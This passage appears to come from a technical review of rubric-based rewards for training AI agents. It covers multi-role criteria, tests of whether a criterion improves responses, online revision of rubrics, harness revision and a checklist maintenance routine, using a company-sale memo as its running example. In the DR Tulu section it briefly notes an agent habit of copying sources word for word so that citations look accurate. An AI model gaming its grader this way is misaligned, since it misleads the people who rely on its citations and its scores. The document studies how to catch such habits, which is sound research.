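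Fu and colleagues tested the criteria on three collections of responses whose relative quality was already known. Across five models, the method picked the better response 3.1 to 16.4 percentage points more often than the best competing method. With the smallest model, they also had a single evaluator write criteria five times, to see whether quantity explained the improvement:

| Source of the criteria | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench |
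|---|---|---|
| Best single role | 37.8% | 44.8% |
| One general evaluator, five times | 43.9% | 45.1% |
| Five roles | 51.2% | 55.1% |

This agrees with the due-diligence result that a new way of looking finds more than repetition does. But part of the advantage may come from having fewer ties. On JudgeBench, most of the methods scored below 50 percent with this model, which is worse than choosing at random between the two responses, probably because many pairs tied and the test counted ties as errors. Five roles probably produce more distinct criteria than five repetitions, which would make the scores finer and ties less common.

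When a model merged overlapping criteria and removed conflicting ones, accuracy fell by at least 5 points with every model tested. Fu and colleagues suggest that agreement between roles is a sign of importance, and merging removes that sign. Keeping the repeats does not cause the problem that ranking by recurrence does, because rare criteria stay on the list with their own weight even as repeated ones gain influence.

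The criteria also served as the reward for training a 3-billion-parameter model. On a test of general abilities, the model scored 63.7, compared with 62.0 for the best competing reward and 57.8 before training. On difficult medical questions, it scored 32.1, compared with 28.7 for the competing reward and 25.6 before training. Most of the medical advantage over the competing reward came from communication (55.1 compared with 43.0) and from following instructions. Accuracy was slightly lower, at 24.3 compared with 25.8. An agent that advises on decisions would gain only a little from communicating the same analysis better.

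None of the five roles would naturally consider the buyer. Even the subject expert's specialty comes from the request, so a request to value an offer will probably produce a valuation expert. A developer could add the other party's adviser as a role, along with someone who must live with the decision if it can't be undone. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of roles can omit a critical viewpoint, but they chose not to let a model select roles for each question, because that model might overlook the same things as the model writing the criteria.

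### Testing whether a criterion improves the advice

More criteria also mean more that sound reasonable but don't help. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, accept a criterion only if meeting it makes a response better. The rubric starts empty, and in each round a model proposes a new criterion or splits an existing one. Other models then write two pairs of responses, all of which meet the criteria accepted so far:

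- For one pair, a model writes a response that meets the new criterion, then changes as little as possible so that it fails.
- For the other, a model writes the best response it can while violating the criterion, then changes as little as possible so that it passes.

A judge compares the responses in each pair, and the criterion stays only if the response that meets it wins both times.

An example in the paper shows why testing a criterion on one pair of responses isn't enough. The question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion is to check the options in at least two separate steps. The method rejects this criterion because a response can explain in one step that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3, and splitting that explanation in two doesn't improve it. Testing only a response with its steps removed would make the criterion appear useful, because removing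 them leaves a bare answer.

The same test could identify a criterion that does not fit the company sale. Memo B is a good response, but it violates criterion 7, which requires the net present value of each option. A competent judge would not prefer a version that met this criterion with an invented figure.

Yang, Pan and colleagues measured how often the resulting rubrics picked the better of two responses, averaged over nine sets of general questions. This test gave half credit for ties:

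| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Criteria written in one step | 71.1% |
| Best competing method | 76.0% |
| Judge compares the text of the rubrics instead of responses | 74.3% |
| Only the pair edited to fail the criterion | 76.1% |
| Only the pair edited to meet the criterion | 77.3% |
| Both pairs | 79.2% |

A judge that sees only the rubrics is more likely to accept an item because it sounds plausible, so the responses are worth writing out. In training, the method gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three small models, although some of the margins were tiny.

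The test depends on how well the judge understands the decision. If the judge treats the sale as a valuation problem, it may dismiss a passage about the buyer's motives as speculation and reject the criterion that requires it. Yang, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can be wrong about qualities it can't verify, such as whether complex code works. The test can also only assess criteria that some model has proposed, so it helps more with criteria that don't fit the decision than with criteria that are missing.

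### When the model misses what is new

A model that doesn't recognize what is new in a decision may leave it out of the criteria it writes. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of failure in ordinary requests. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human-written criteria required the response to ask for the missing rate. The machine-written criteria checked the arithmetic, so they favored a response that assumed 3 percent over one that asked.

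The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of responses, with criteria that people wrote from the request alone. Seven models judged the pairs, and they picked the better response 47 to 60 percent of the time with their own criteria and 73 to 85 percent with the human ones. Writing more rubrics didn't help. Gemini 3 Flash was 75.4 percent accurate with two criteria chosen at random from each human list and 58.0 percent accurate with its own full list.

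Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary ones. The models are also older than today's best, but an October 2026 test with newer models had similar results. Skalnes and colleagues had three models write criteria for 105 medical questions, then edited responses to meet all the criteria. Responses edited to meet Qwen3.8-27B's criteria met no more of the experts' criteria than before, and those edited to meet Claude Opus 5's met slightly more. But making responses fail the generated criteria also made them fail many of the experts'. Generated criteria may therefore be useful for noticing that an agent has become worse, but less useful as a training reward, which has to make the agent better.

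Criteria from other decisions can fill some of the gaps. *From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao, 2026) describes a method that sorts past criteria by underlying requirement instead of topic. In its example, someone wants a hotel room for two nights for at most $300 in total. A similar hotel request has a limit per night and doesn't mention fees, but a restaurant booking has the right requirement, that the total includes every mandatory charge. On held-out requests from *RubricBench*, the method raised accuracy from 47.1 to 53.3 percent, closing 22 percent of the gap to human-written criteria. Similarly, a criterion about the other party's aims could carry over from a wage negotiation to the company sale, but a model first has to recognize that the requirement is relevant.

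The risk is greatest if one model writes the memo, the criteria and the verdicts. If that model treats the offer as a valuation problem, memo A can earn full marks on ten new criteria about cash flows and discount rates. The title of a fixed checklist for capital investments wouldn't fit the case, so a grader might answer "not applicable". But the generated list includes the price and the names of the company and the buyer, so it looks as though it was made for the decision.

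Using a different model to write the criteria may help. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that rubrics from one model tend to resemble each other but differ considerably from those of other models. All the models may still miss the same thing, as they did on many KWBench tasks.

A developer can measure the problem by scoring coverage of new requirements separately from those shared with familiar decisions. Suppose experts list 20 requirements for the company sale, and the 4 that concern the buyer are new. If the generated criteria cover 15 of the 16 familiar requirements and 1 of the 4 new ones, overall coverage is 0.80, but coverage of the new requirements is only 0.25.

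If the second figure is low, asking a negotiator one question, what makes this offer unlike an ordinary investment, may help more than generating another hundred criteria. Zhang and colleagues compared the criteria from five methods with the human lists. The method that started from broad criteria written by people recovered the most, 54 percent, while the others recovered 26 to 48 percent.

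## Revising criteria as the agent changes

Criteria that an expert or a model writes before training cover only the memos their author imagined. Training then changes how the agent writes. It may pick up a bad habit that no criterion penalizes, or find a good idea that no criterion rewards. Several methods therefore revise the list during training, usually by repeating this loop:

1. The agent writes several responses to the same prompt.
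2. A model compares them with one another, or with responses from an earlier version of the agent, and looks for differences and failures that the criteria ignore.
3. The model turns these into new criteria and removes duplicates.
4. A grader scores the responses on the new list, and training continues.
5. A program retires criteria that no longer separate good responses from bad ones.

In the company sale, the comparison could reveal memo B's point about the deadline, but only while the agent still writes some memos like memo B.

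### Comparing pairs of responses

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* describes a simple way to revise criteria as the agent changes. For each prompt, the current policy writes eight responses, and either the untrained model or the policy from the previous step writes eight more. A model reads them in pairs and proposes criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't cover. It is told not to use its own knowledge, so every new criterion has to come from one of the two responses. This limits invented requirements, but it also rules out any point that both responses lack. The method adds about eight criteria per prompt to the human-written ones.

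A bound in the paper explains why this could help. Suppose the true reward depends on the listed criteria and on missing ones with weights $w_I$. Let $g_U$ be the update that training would make under the true reward, and $g_R$ the update it makes under the rubric. Then

$$\|g_U-g_R\|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

Each criterion scores 0 or 1, so the missing criteria can change a response's reward by at most their total weight, $\|w_I\|_1$. The other factor in the bound measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. Adding one of the missing criteria lowers the bound.

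The bound assumes that every listed criterion is true and has the right weight, so it doesn't cover misfit criteria, and adding a mistaken criterion can increase the error. The bound also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose a group has two memos that score 0.81 and 0.80, and a missing criterion would add 0.02 to the second. The missing weight is tiny, but GRPO gives the memos advantages of +1 and −1 when they should be −1 and +1.

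The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on general requests and, separately, on expert science and math questions. The first and last columns below give scores on held-out prompts with human-written criteria. The middle columns show how often a judge preferred the model's answers on AlpacaEval, a public test of general requests:

| Criteria used in training | General requests | AlpacaEval wins | Wins after adjusting for length | Expert questions |
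|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 55.4 | 30.0% | 28.2% | 33.6 |
| Human-written, fixed | 61.0 | 46.4% | 28.0% | 39.2 |
| Plus the same general requirements for every prompt | 59.4 | 44.4% | 30.3% | 39.7 |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1% | 29.4% | 40.9 |
| Plus criteria from pairs (current and previous policy) | 63.2 | 55.0% | 30.4% | 41.5 |

In every column, revising the criteria gave better results than using the fixed list. Adjusting for length shrinks the gain on AlpacaEval from 8.6 to 2.4 points, so much of it probably came from longer answers. On the human-written criteria, pairs did only slightly better than single responses.

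### Criteria based on searches

An agent that researches questions online can find facts that whoever wrote its rubric didn't know. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent with two sets of criteria for each question. Before training, a model searches the web and writes a permanent set from what it finds. During training, it reads all the agent's answers and search results for a question and adds criteria that reward newly found knowledge or penalize bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate.

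To compare ways of writing the starting criteria, Shao and colleagues trained an early version of the agent for 500 steps without any revision. One run used a general prompt that asked a judge to score each answer. The others used criteria written for each question, either from a model's own knowledge ("closed-book") or after a search:

| Criteria | Scientific literature | Health | Scholarly questions | General research | Average |
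|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| General | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Closed-book | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Search-based | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

Search-based criteria produced the best average score, but nearly all the improvement was on scientific literature, the field that supplied the training questions. On the other three tests, the agent's scores stayed about the same or fell slightly with search-based criteria, while the other kinds of criteria lowered them. For the company sale, this supports having a model look up how buyers use deadlines and exclusivity before it writes criteria.

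In a longer run, revising the criteria raised the average score by up to 2 points compared with using search-based criteria alone, and the difference grew during training. But higher training scores did not always lead to higher test scores.

The retirement rule is a greater concern for unfamiliar decisions. After each round, Shao and colleagues remove any added criterion that gives every response the same score, then keep those with the largest standard deviations. If every memo ignores the buyer's motives, a criterion about them has a standard deviation of zero and is removed when the agent most needs it. Even if one memo in eight meets the criterion, its standard deviation is only 0.33, compared with 0.50 for a criterion that half the memos meet. A difference in formatting could therefore outrank the point about the deadline.

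### When other researchers repeat the methods

These methods have done less well in other researchers' experiments. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested pairwise comparison on difficult medical questions. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapted DR Tulu's method to writing video scripts. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a separate project, used an external model the same size as the policy to revise criteria for medicine, writing and science.

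| Revision method | Test | Fixed criteria | Revised criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison, 4-billion-parameter policy | Medical questions | 15.82 | 5.92 |
| Pairwise comparison, 8-billion-parameter policy | Medical questions | 20.47 | 20.23 |
| Adapted from DR Tulu | Video scripts | 71.98 | 70.37 |
| External model, 8-billion-parameter policy | Average of five tests | 52.90 | 53.19 |
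| External model, 14-billion-parameter policy | Average of five tests | 59.05 | 59.07 |

Each comparison comes from a paper that promotes another method, so the researchers had less reason to tune these versions carefully. Ding and colleagues also ran each experiment only once. Still, revising criteria clearly doesn't help by default. In the first row, the model had scored 13.04 before this stage of training, so training with revised criteria made it much worse.

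### What made revision work

Guan and colleagues' method raised the averages to 56.28 and 61.13. It trains the policy to write both responses and criteria. For each question, the policy produces eight responses and four sets of new criteria. It earns a reward for criteria that are valid, separate the responses, and rank them much as the other sets do. A frozen copy of the original model checks validity. The method keeps up to ten useful criteria per question in a memory for later rounds and never changes the starting criteria.

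They tested the parts on medical questions with the smaller policy. HealthBench supplied the training questions, and LLMEval-Med is a separate Chinese collection:

| Version | HealthBench (held-out questions) | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 34.19 | 49.25 |
| Fixed criteria | 38.89 | 52.95 |
| GPT-4.1 revises the criteria | 42.25 | 52.92 |
| Full method | 45.13 | 53.75 |
| Without training the criteria writer | 41.58 | 49.93 |
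| Without the validity check | 43.13 | 47.81 |
| Without the reward for separating responses | 38.92 | 51.11 |
| Without the reward for agreement | 40.80 | 50.16 |
| Without memory | 42.26 | 52.41 |

GPT-4.1 revised the criteria better than the external model of the policy's own size, which reached 39.53 on HealthBench and 51.73 on LLMEval-Med. But on LLMEval-Med, GPT-4.1's revisions were no better than fixed criteria. Removing any one part of the full method made it worse than fixed criteria on LLMEval-Med. Removing the validity check hurt most there, leaving the policy worse than before training. Human reviewers found that 39 percent of the criteria in the final memory were invalid without the check, and 5 percent with it. Many of the invalid criteria contained factual errors or arbitrary demands about length and style.

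Human reviewers also compared the final answers to 50 medical questions. They preferred the full method's answer on 24 questions and the answer from the model trained with GPT-4.1's revisions on 19, which is too close to establish a difference. They liked the full method's answers for being concise and relevant, but more often judged the other methods' answers more complete.

Tian and colleagues instead allow a criterion to be replaced only when every current response earns full marks on it. A criterion that every response fails stays on the list, since it may be an important requirement that the agent hasn't learned. This protects the criterion about the buyer's motives, which DR Tulu's rule would remove. Across four training runs, the average score for video scripts was 75.80 when the replacements targeted flaws seen in the responses, 73.96 when they targeted desirable qualities, and 71.98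 with fixed criteria. A criterion about a flaw also leaves more ways to fix the flaw. For example, "Does not treat the buyer's deadline as fixed without checking" lets the owner either ask for an extension or explain why asking would be unwise.

### Whether the list has to keep changing

Revision could help because the criteria keep pace with the agent, or because it eventually produces a better list. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMARIS*, ran an experiment that separates these explanations. Their system keeps a record of each diagnosis and each change to the criteria, and consults it before making another change. They also took the final list from one training run and used it, unchanged, from the start of a new one:

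| Criteria | Science | Medicine | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial list, fixed | 38.9 | 33.7 | 57.1 |
| Revised without consulting the record | 39.1 | 33.9 | 57.4 |
| Final list, fixed from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 | 59.9 |
| Revised with the record | 41.2 | 35.5 | 60.3 |

The final list, kept fixed during training, gave at least 87 percent of the improvement, and the remaining differences are small enough to be chance. A developer can therefore use one run to improve the checklist, then freeze it and train again from the original model. This also gives the agent a fresh start if the first run has made memos like B rare. A second run costs more, and Wu and colleagues warn that a list developed with one family of models may work less well for another.

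Consulting the record also prevented back-and-forth changes. Developers of decision checklists could likewise record why they removed a criterion, so that nobody restores it a month later without new evidence.

### Revising the software around an agent

An agent can also improve through changes to its harness, without any change to the model's weights. The harness is the software around the model, including its instructions, tools, memory and rules for when to stop. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes RuHarness, which alternates between revising the harness and revising the criteria.

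A model studies failed runs and proposes criteria for recurring mistakes. In a separate step, a judge marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable in every run, without seeing whether the run succeeded. The system compares these marks with the results to find the criteria that best explain current failures, and uses up to ten of them to guide changes to the harness. It keeps a change only if the agent does better on separate validation tasks.

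Suppose a developer tries this on 50 memos and a criterion about the other party's aims:

| | Satisfied | Violated | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 memos that experts accept | 21 | 3 | 6 |
| 20 memos that experts reject | 4 | 12 | 4 |

Three of the measures that RuHarness combines are then

$$\text{discrimination}=\frac{12}{16}-\frac{3}{24}=0.625\qquad\text{coverage of failures}=\frac{12}{20}=0.60$$

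$$\text{predictive value}=\frac{12}{15}-\frac{16}{40}=0.40$$

The last figure is the chance that experts reject a memo that violates the criterion, minus the chance that they reject a memo to which the criterion applies, whether or not the memo violates it. The example uses experts' verdicts because judging memos by success or failure would bring luck back into the assessment. RuHarness can safely use results on tasks such as code repair, where tests show whether the repair works.

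On held-out tasks, RuHarness averaged 53.7 percent with one model, compared with 49.2 for the best rival and 44.2 for the original harness. With another model, the averages were 38.0, 32.7 and 24.5. When Chen and colleagues kept the initial criteria fixed, the first model averaged 44.4, lower than the 45.8 it reached with no criteria. They looked more closely at office tasks and found that the fixed criteria described fewer and fewer of the agent's current failures. The harness had already solved some of the problems in the criteria, so the criteria directed later changes to the wrong places.

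This is stronger evidence for continued revision than *AMARIS* provides, but the comparison is different. The fixed criteria in RuHarness were the initial ones. Chen and colleagues did not try starting over with the final list, and they did not repeat the fixed-criteria run. Some test sets were also small, with only 36 tasks in one field.

These failures concern how carefully the agent worked. On office tasks, the criteria first covered running each script, then reading its error messages, and then checking that the output file existed and had the right name. Such mistakes are plain in a record of the agent's work, but a misunderstanding of why a buyer set a deadline would be harder to see there.

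Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCoach*, revise criteria for how agents use skills, which are written procedures with any scripts they need. A model proposes small changes based on one set of runs, and the system accepts them only if they improve grading on another. Changes may not delete a critical step. On 50 test cases, coverage of key points written by people rose from 71.6 to 83.7 percent, and agreement with human decisions to accept or reject a run rose from 82 to 96 percent. The revised criteria were also better for choosing training examples:

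| Training examples | 4-billion-parameter model | 9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 14% |
| Runs that passed the final test | 6% | 18% |
| Runs that also met the initial criteria | 16% | 28% |
| Runs that also met the revised criteria | 24% | 32% |

An agent can pass the final test through trial and error or after choosing the wrong procedure. Selecting its training examples by success alone teaches it those habits too, much as judging a decision by its outcome rewards luck.

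### Whether revision prepares an agent for new types of decision

None of these experiments shows that revised criteria work for an unfamiliar type of decision. The held-out tasks for RuHarness come from the same five fields as its training tasks. *SkillCoach* refines each rubric using runs on the task it grades, so better coverage of that task doesn't show that the criteria would suit another.

Results on less familiar tests are weaker than the main results. The full method in *EvoRubric* gained 6.2 points over fixed criteria on HealthBench but only 0.8 on LLMEval-Med. Ding and colleagues found a sharper contrast when they trained a policy and a criteria writer together without reference criteria. The policy improved from 12.62 to 18.85 on difficult questions from the collection it trained on, but fell from 15.14 to 11.32 on other medical questions and from 47.76 to 34.47 on a test of following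 instructions. When they also rewarded the writer for staying close to a reference list and for helping the policy meet it, all three scores rose above the untrained model's. This supports keeping a stable set of criteria, although the reference list also supplies information about good answers.

Revision can help with a new decision type once the agent starts to meet it in training, but a criterion for a rare type may be rejected because it seldom applies. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training decisions involve a strategic counterparty. A criterion about the other party's aims doesn't apply to the other 950. RuHarness rejects any new criterion that is inapplicable in more than 80 percent of runs, so it would reject this one, which is inapplicable in 95 percent. Developers should calculate these percentages within each decision type instead of across the whole training set.

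The leave-one-type-out test can show whether revising a checklist improves its coverage of decision types other than those that prompted the revision. For example, the developer withholds every company sale from training and revision, then compares the original and final checklists on company sales. If coverage rises from 0.55 to 0.58 on company sales but from 0.90 to 0.98 on machine purchases, the revision has mostly refined what the checklist already covered.

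### What revision costs

Scores from different versions of a checklist aren't comparable. If an agent switches from memo A, which scores 0.90 on the original list, to memo B, which scores 0.75 on the repaired one, its score falls even though its advice has improved. *RARE* keeps the number of criteria and their maximum scores constant, so the scale stays at 0 to 1, but replacing easy criteria with harder ones still changes what a score of 0.75 means.

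Revised criteria can also fit the current policy too closely. As the policy's memos become more alike, the differences between them are increasingly likely to be stylistic, but a model asked to find differences will still find some. If a developer adds eight criteria to a list of ten and weights them all equally, the new ones make up 44 percent of the score. The developer can prevent this by limiting the total weight of recent additions.

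Retiring a criterion can remove protection without improving training. A criterion that every memo meets has no effect on GRPO's updates, but if kept, it affects them again as soon as one memo fails it. The main reason to retire it is to reduce grading. As a compromise, RuHarness makes such criteria dormant and reactivates them if the old failure returns, though it eventually retires those that stay dormant.

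Shared blind spots are harder to detect. In *EvoRubric*, the four sets of criteria come from the same policy, and the model that checks them is an earlier copy of it, so they may all miss the same thing. Ding and colleagues warn that a policy and a criteria writer built on the same model may amplify each other's biases. Their version without reference criteria became much better at judging safety questions, probably because its medical training emphasized safety, but the improvement did not carry over evenly to other subjects. Shao and colleagues found that their method still worked when one small model wrote and applied the criteria for a policy built from that same model. Using the same small model reduces the cost, but the result doesn't show that the criteria cover what both models tend to miss.

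Constant revision also takes computing power. *AMARIS* used about 2.7 million tokens per training step, mostly to analyze individual responses. Waiting for each revision nearly doubled the training time, while revising in the background added about 5 percent and gave similar results.

### A maintenance routine

Revising a decision checklist at set intervals is easier to control than changing it at every training step. None of the studies tested the following routine as a whole, but most of its parts come from them:

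1. Keep a fixed core that only experts may change, including general criteria about the frame and alternatives and any critical requirement for a known decision type. Give it most of the weight.
2. Before training, set aside a constant test of decisions, expert requirements and ranked memos. Don't show any of it to the people or models that revise the criteria.
3. At each interval, collect memos from the current agent, the untrained model, a different model and, where possible, an expert. The outside memos may contain good ideas that the agent no longer produces.
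4. Ask for new criteria based on differences and failures, with the passage that supports each one. Have an expert or an unrelated model check that the criterion is valid.
5. Try each change on saved memos that experts have already ranked, and reject it if it makes the ranking worse. These memos have to be separate from the constant test.
6. Make a criterion dormant if every memo meets it, and check it again at each interval. Keep a valid criterion that every memo fails, and add an example or instruction that helps the agent meet it.
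7. Record the change in a version log with its date, reason, supporting memo and approver. Score the saved memos under both the old and new versions.
8. Run the constant test on the agent. If the training score rises while the test result falls, stop training and return to the last good version of both the checklist and the policy.
9. When few useful changes remain, freeze the list and train again from the original model.

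Repeatedly checking the constant test also influences the developer's choices, even if nobody copies criteria from it. These repeated checks should therefore exclude the decision type reserved for the final test.

For the company sale, the version log could begin like this:

| Version | Change | Reason | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ten criteria for capital investments | Initial list | 0.90 | 0.60 |
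| 2 | Add three criteria about the buyer | Experts prefer memo B, but no criterion rewards its main point | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Remove criterion 7 for company sales | It encourages invented values for options such as asking for an extension | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Memo A's score fell and memo B's rose from version 1 to version 2, although neither memo changed. Anyone comparing agents trained under different versions would have to regrade the agents' memos with the same version.
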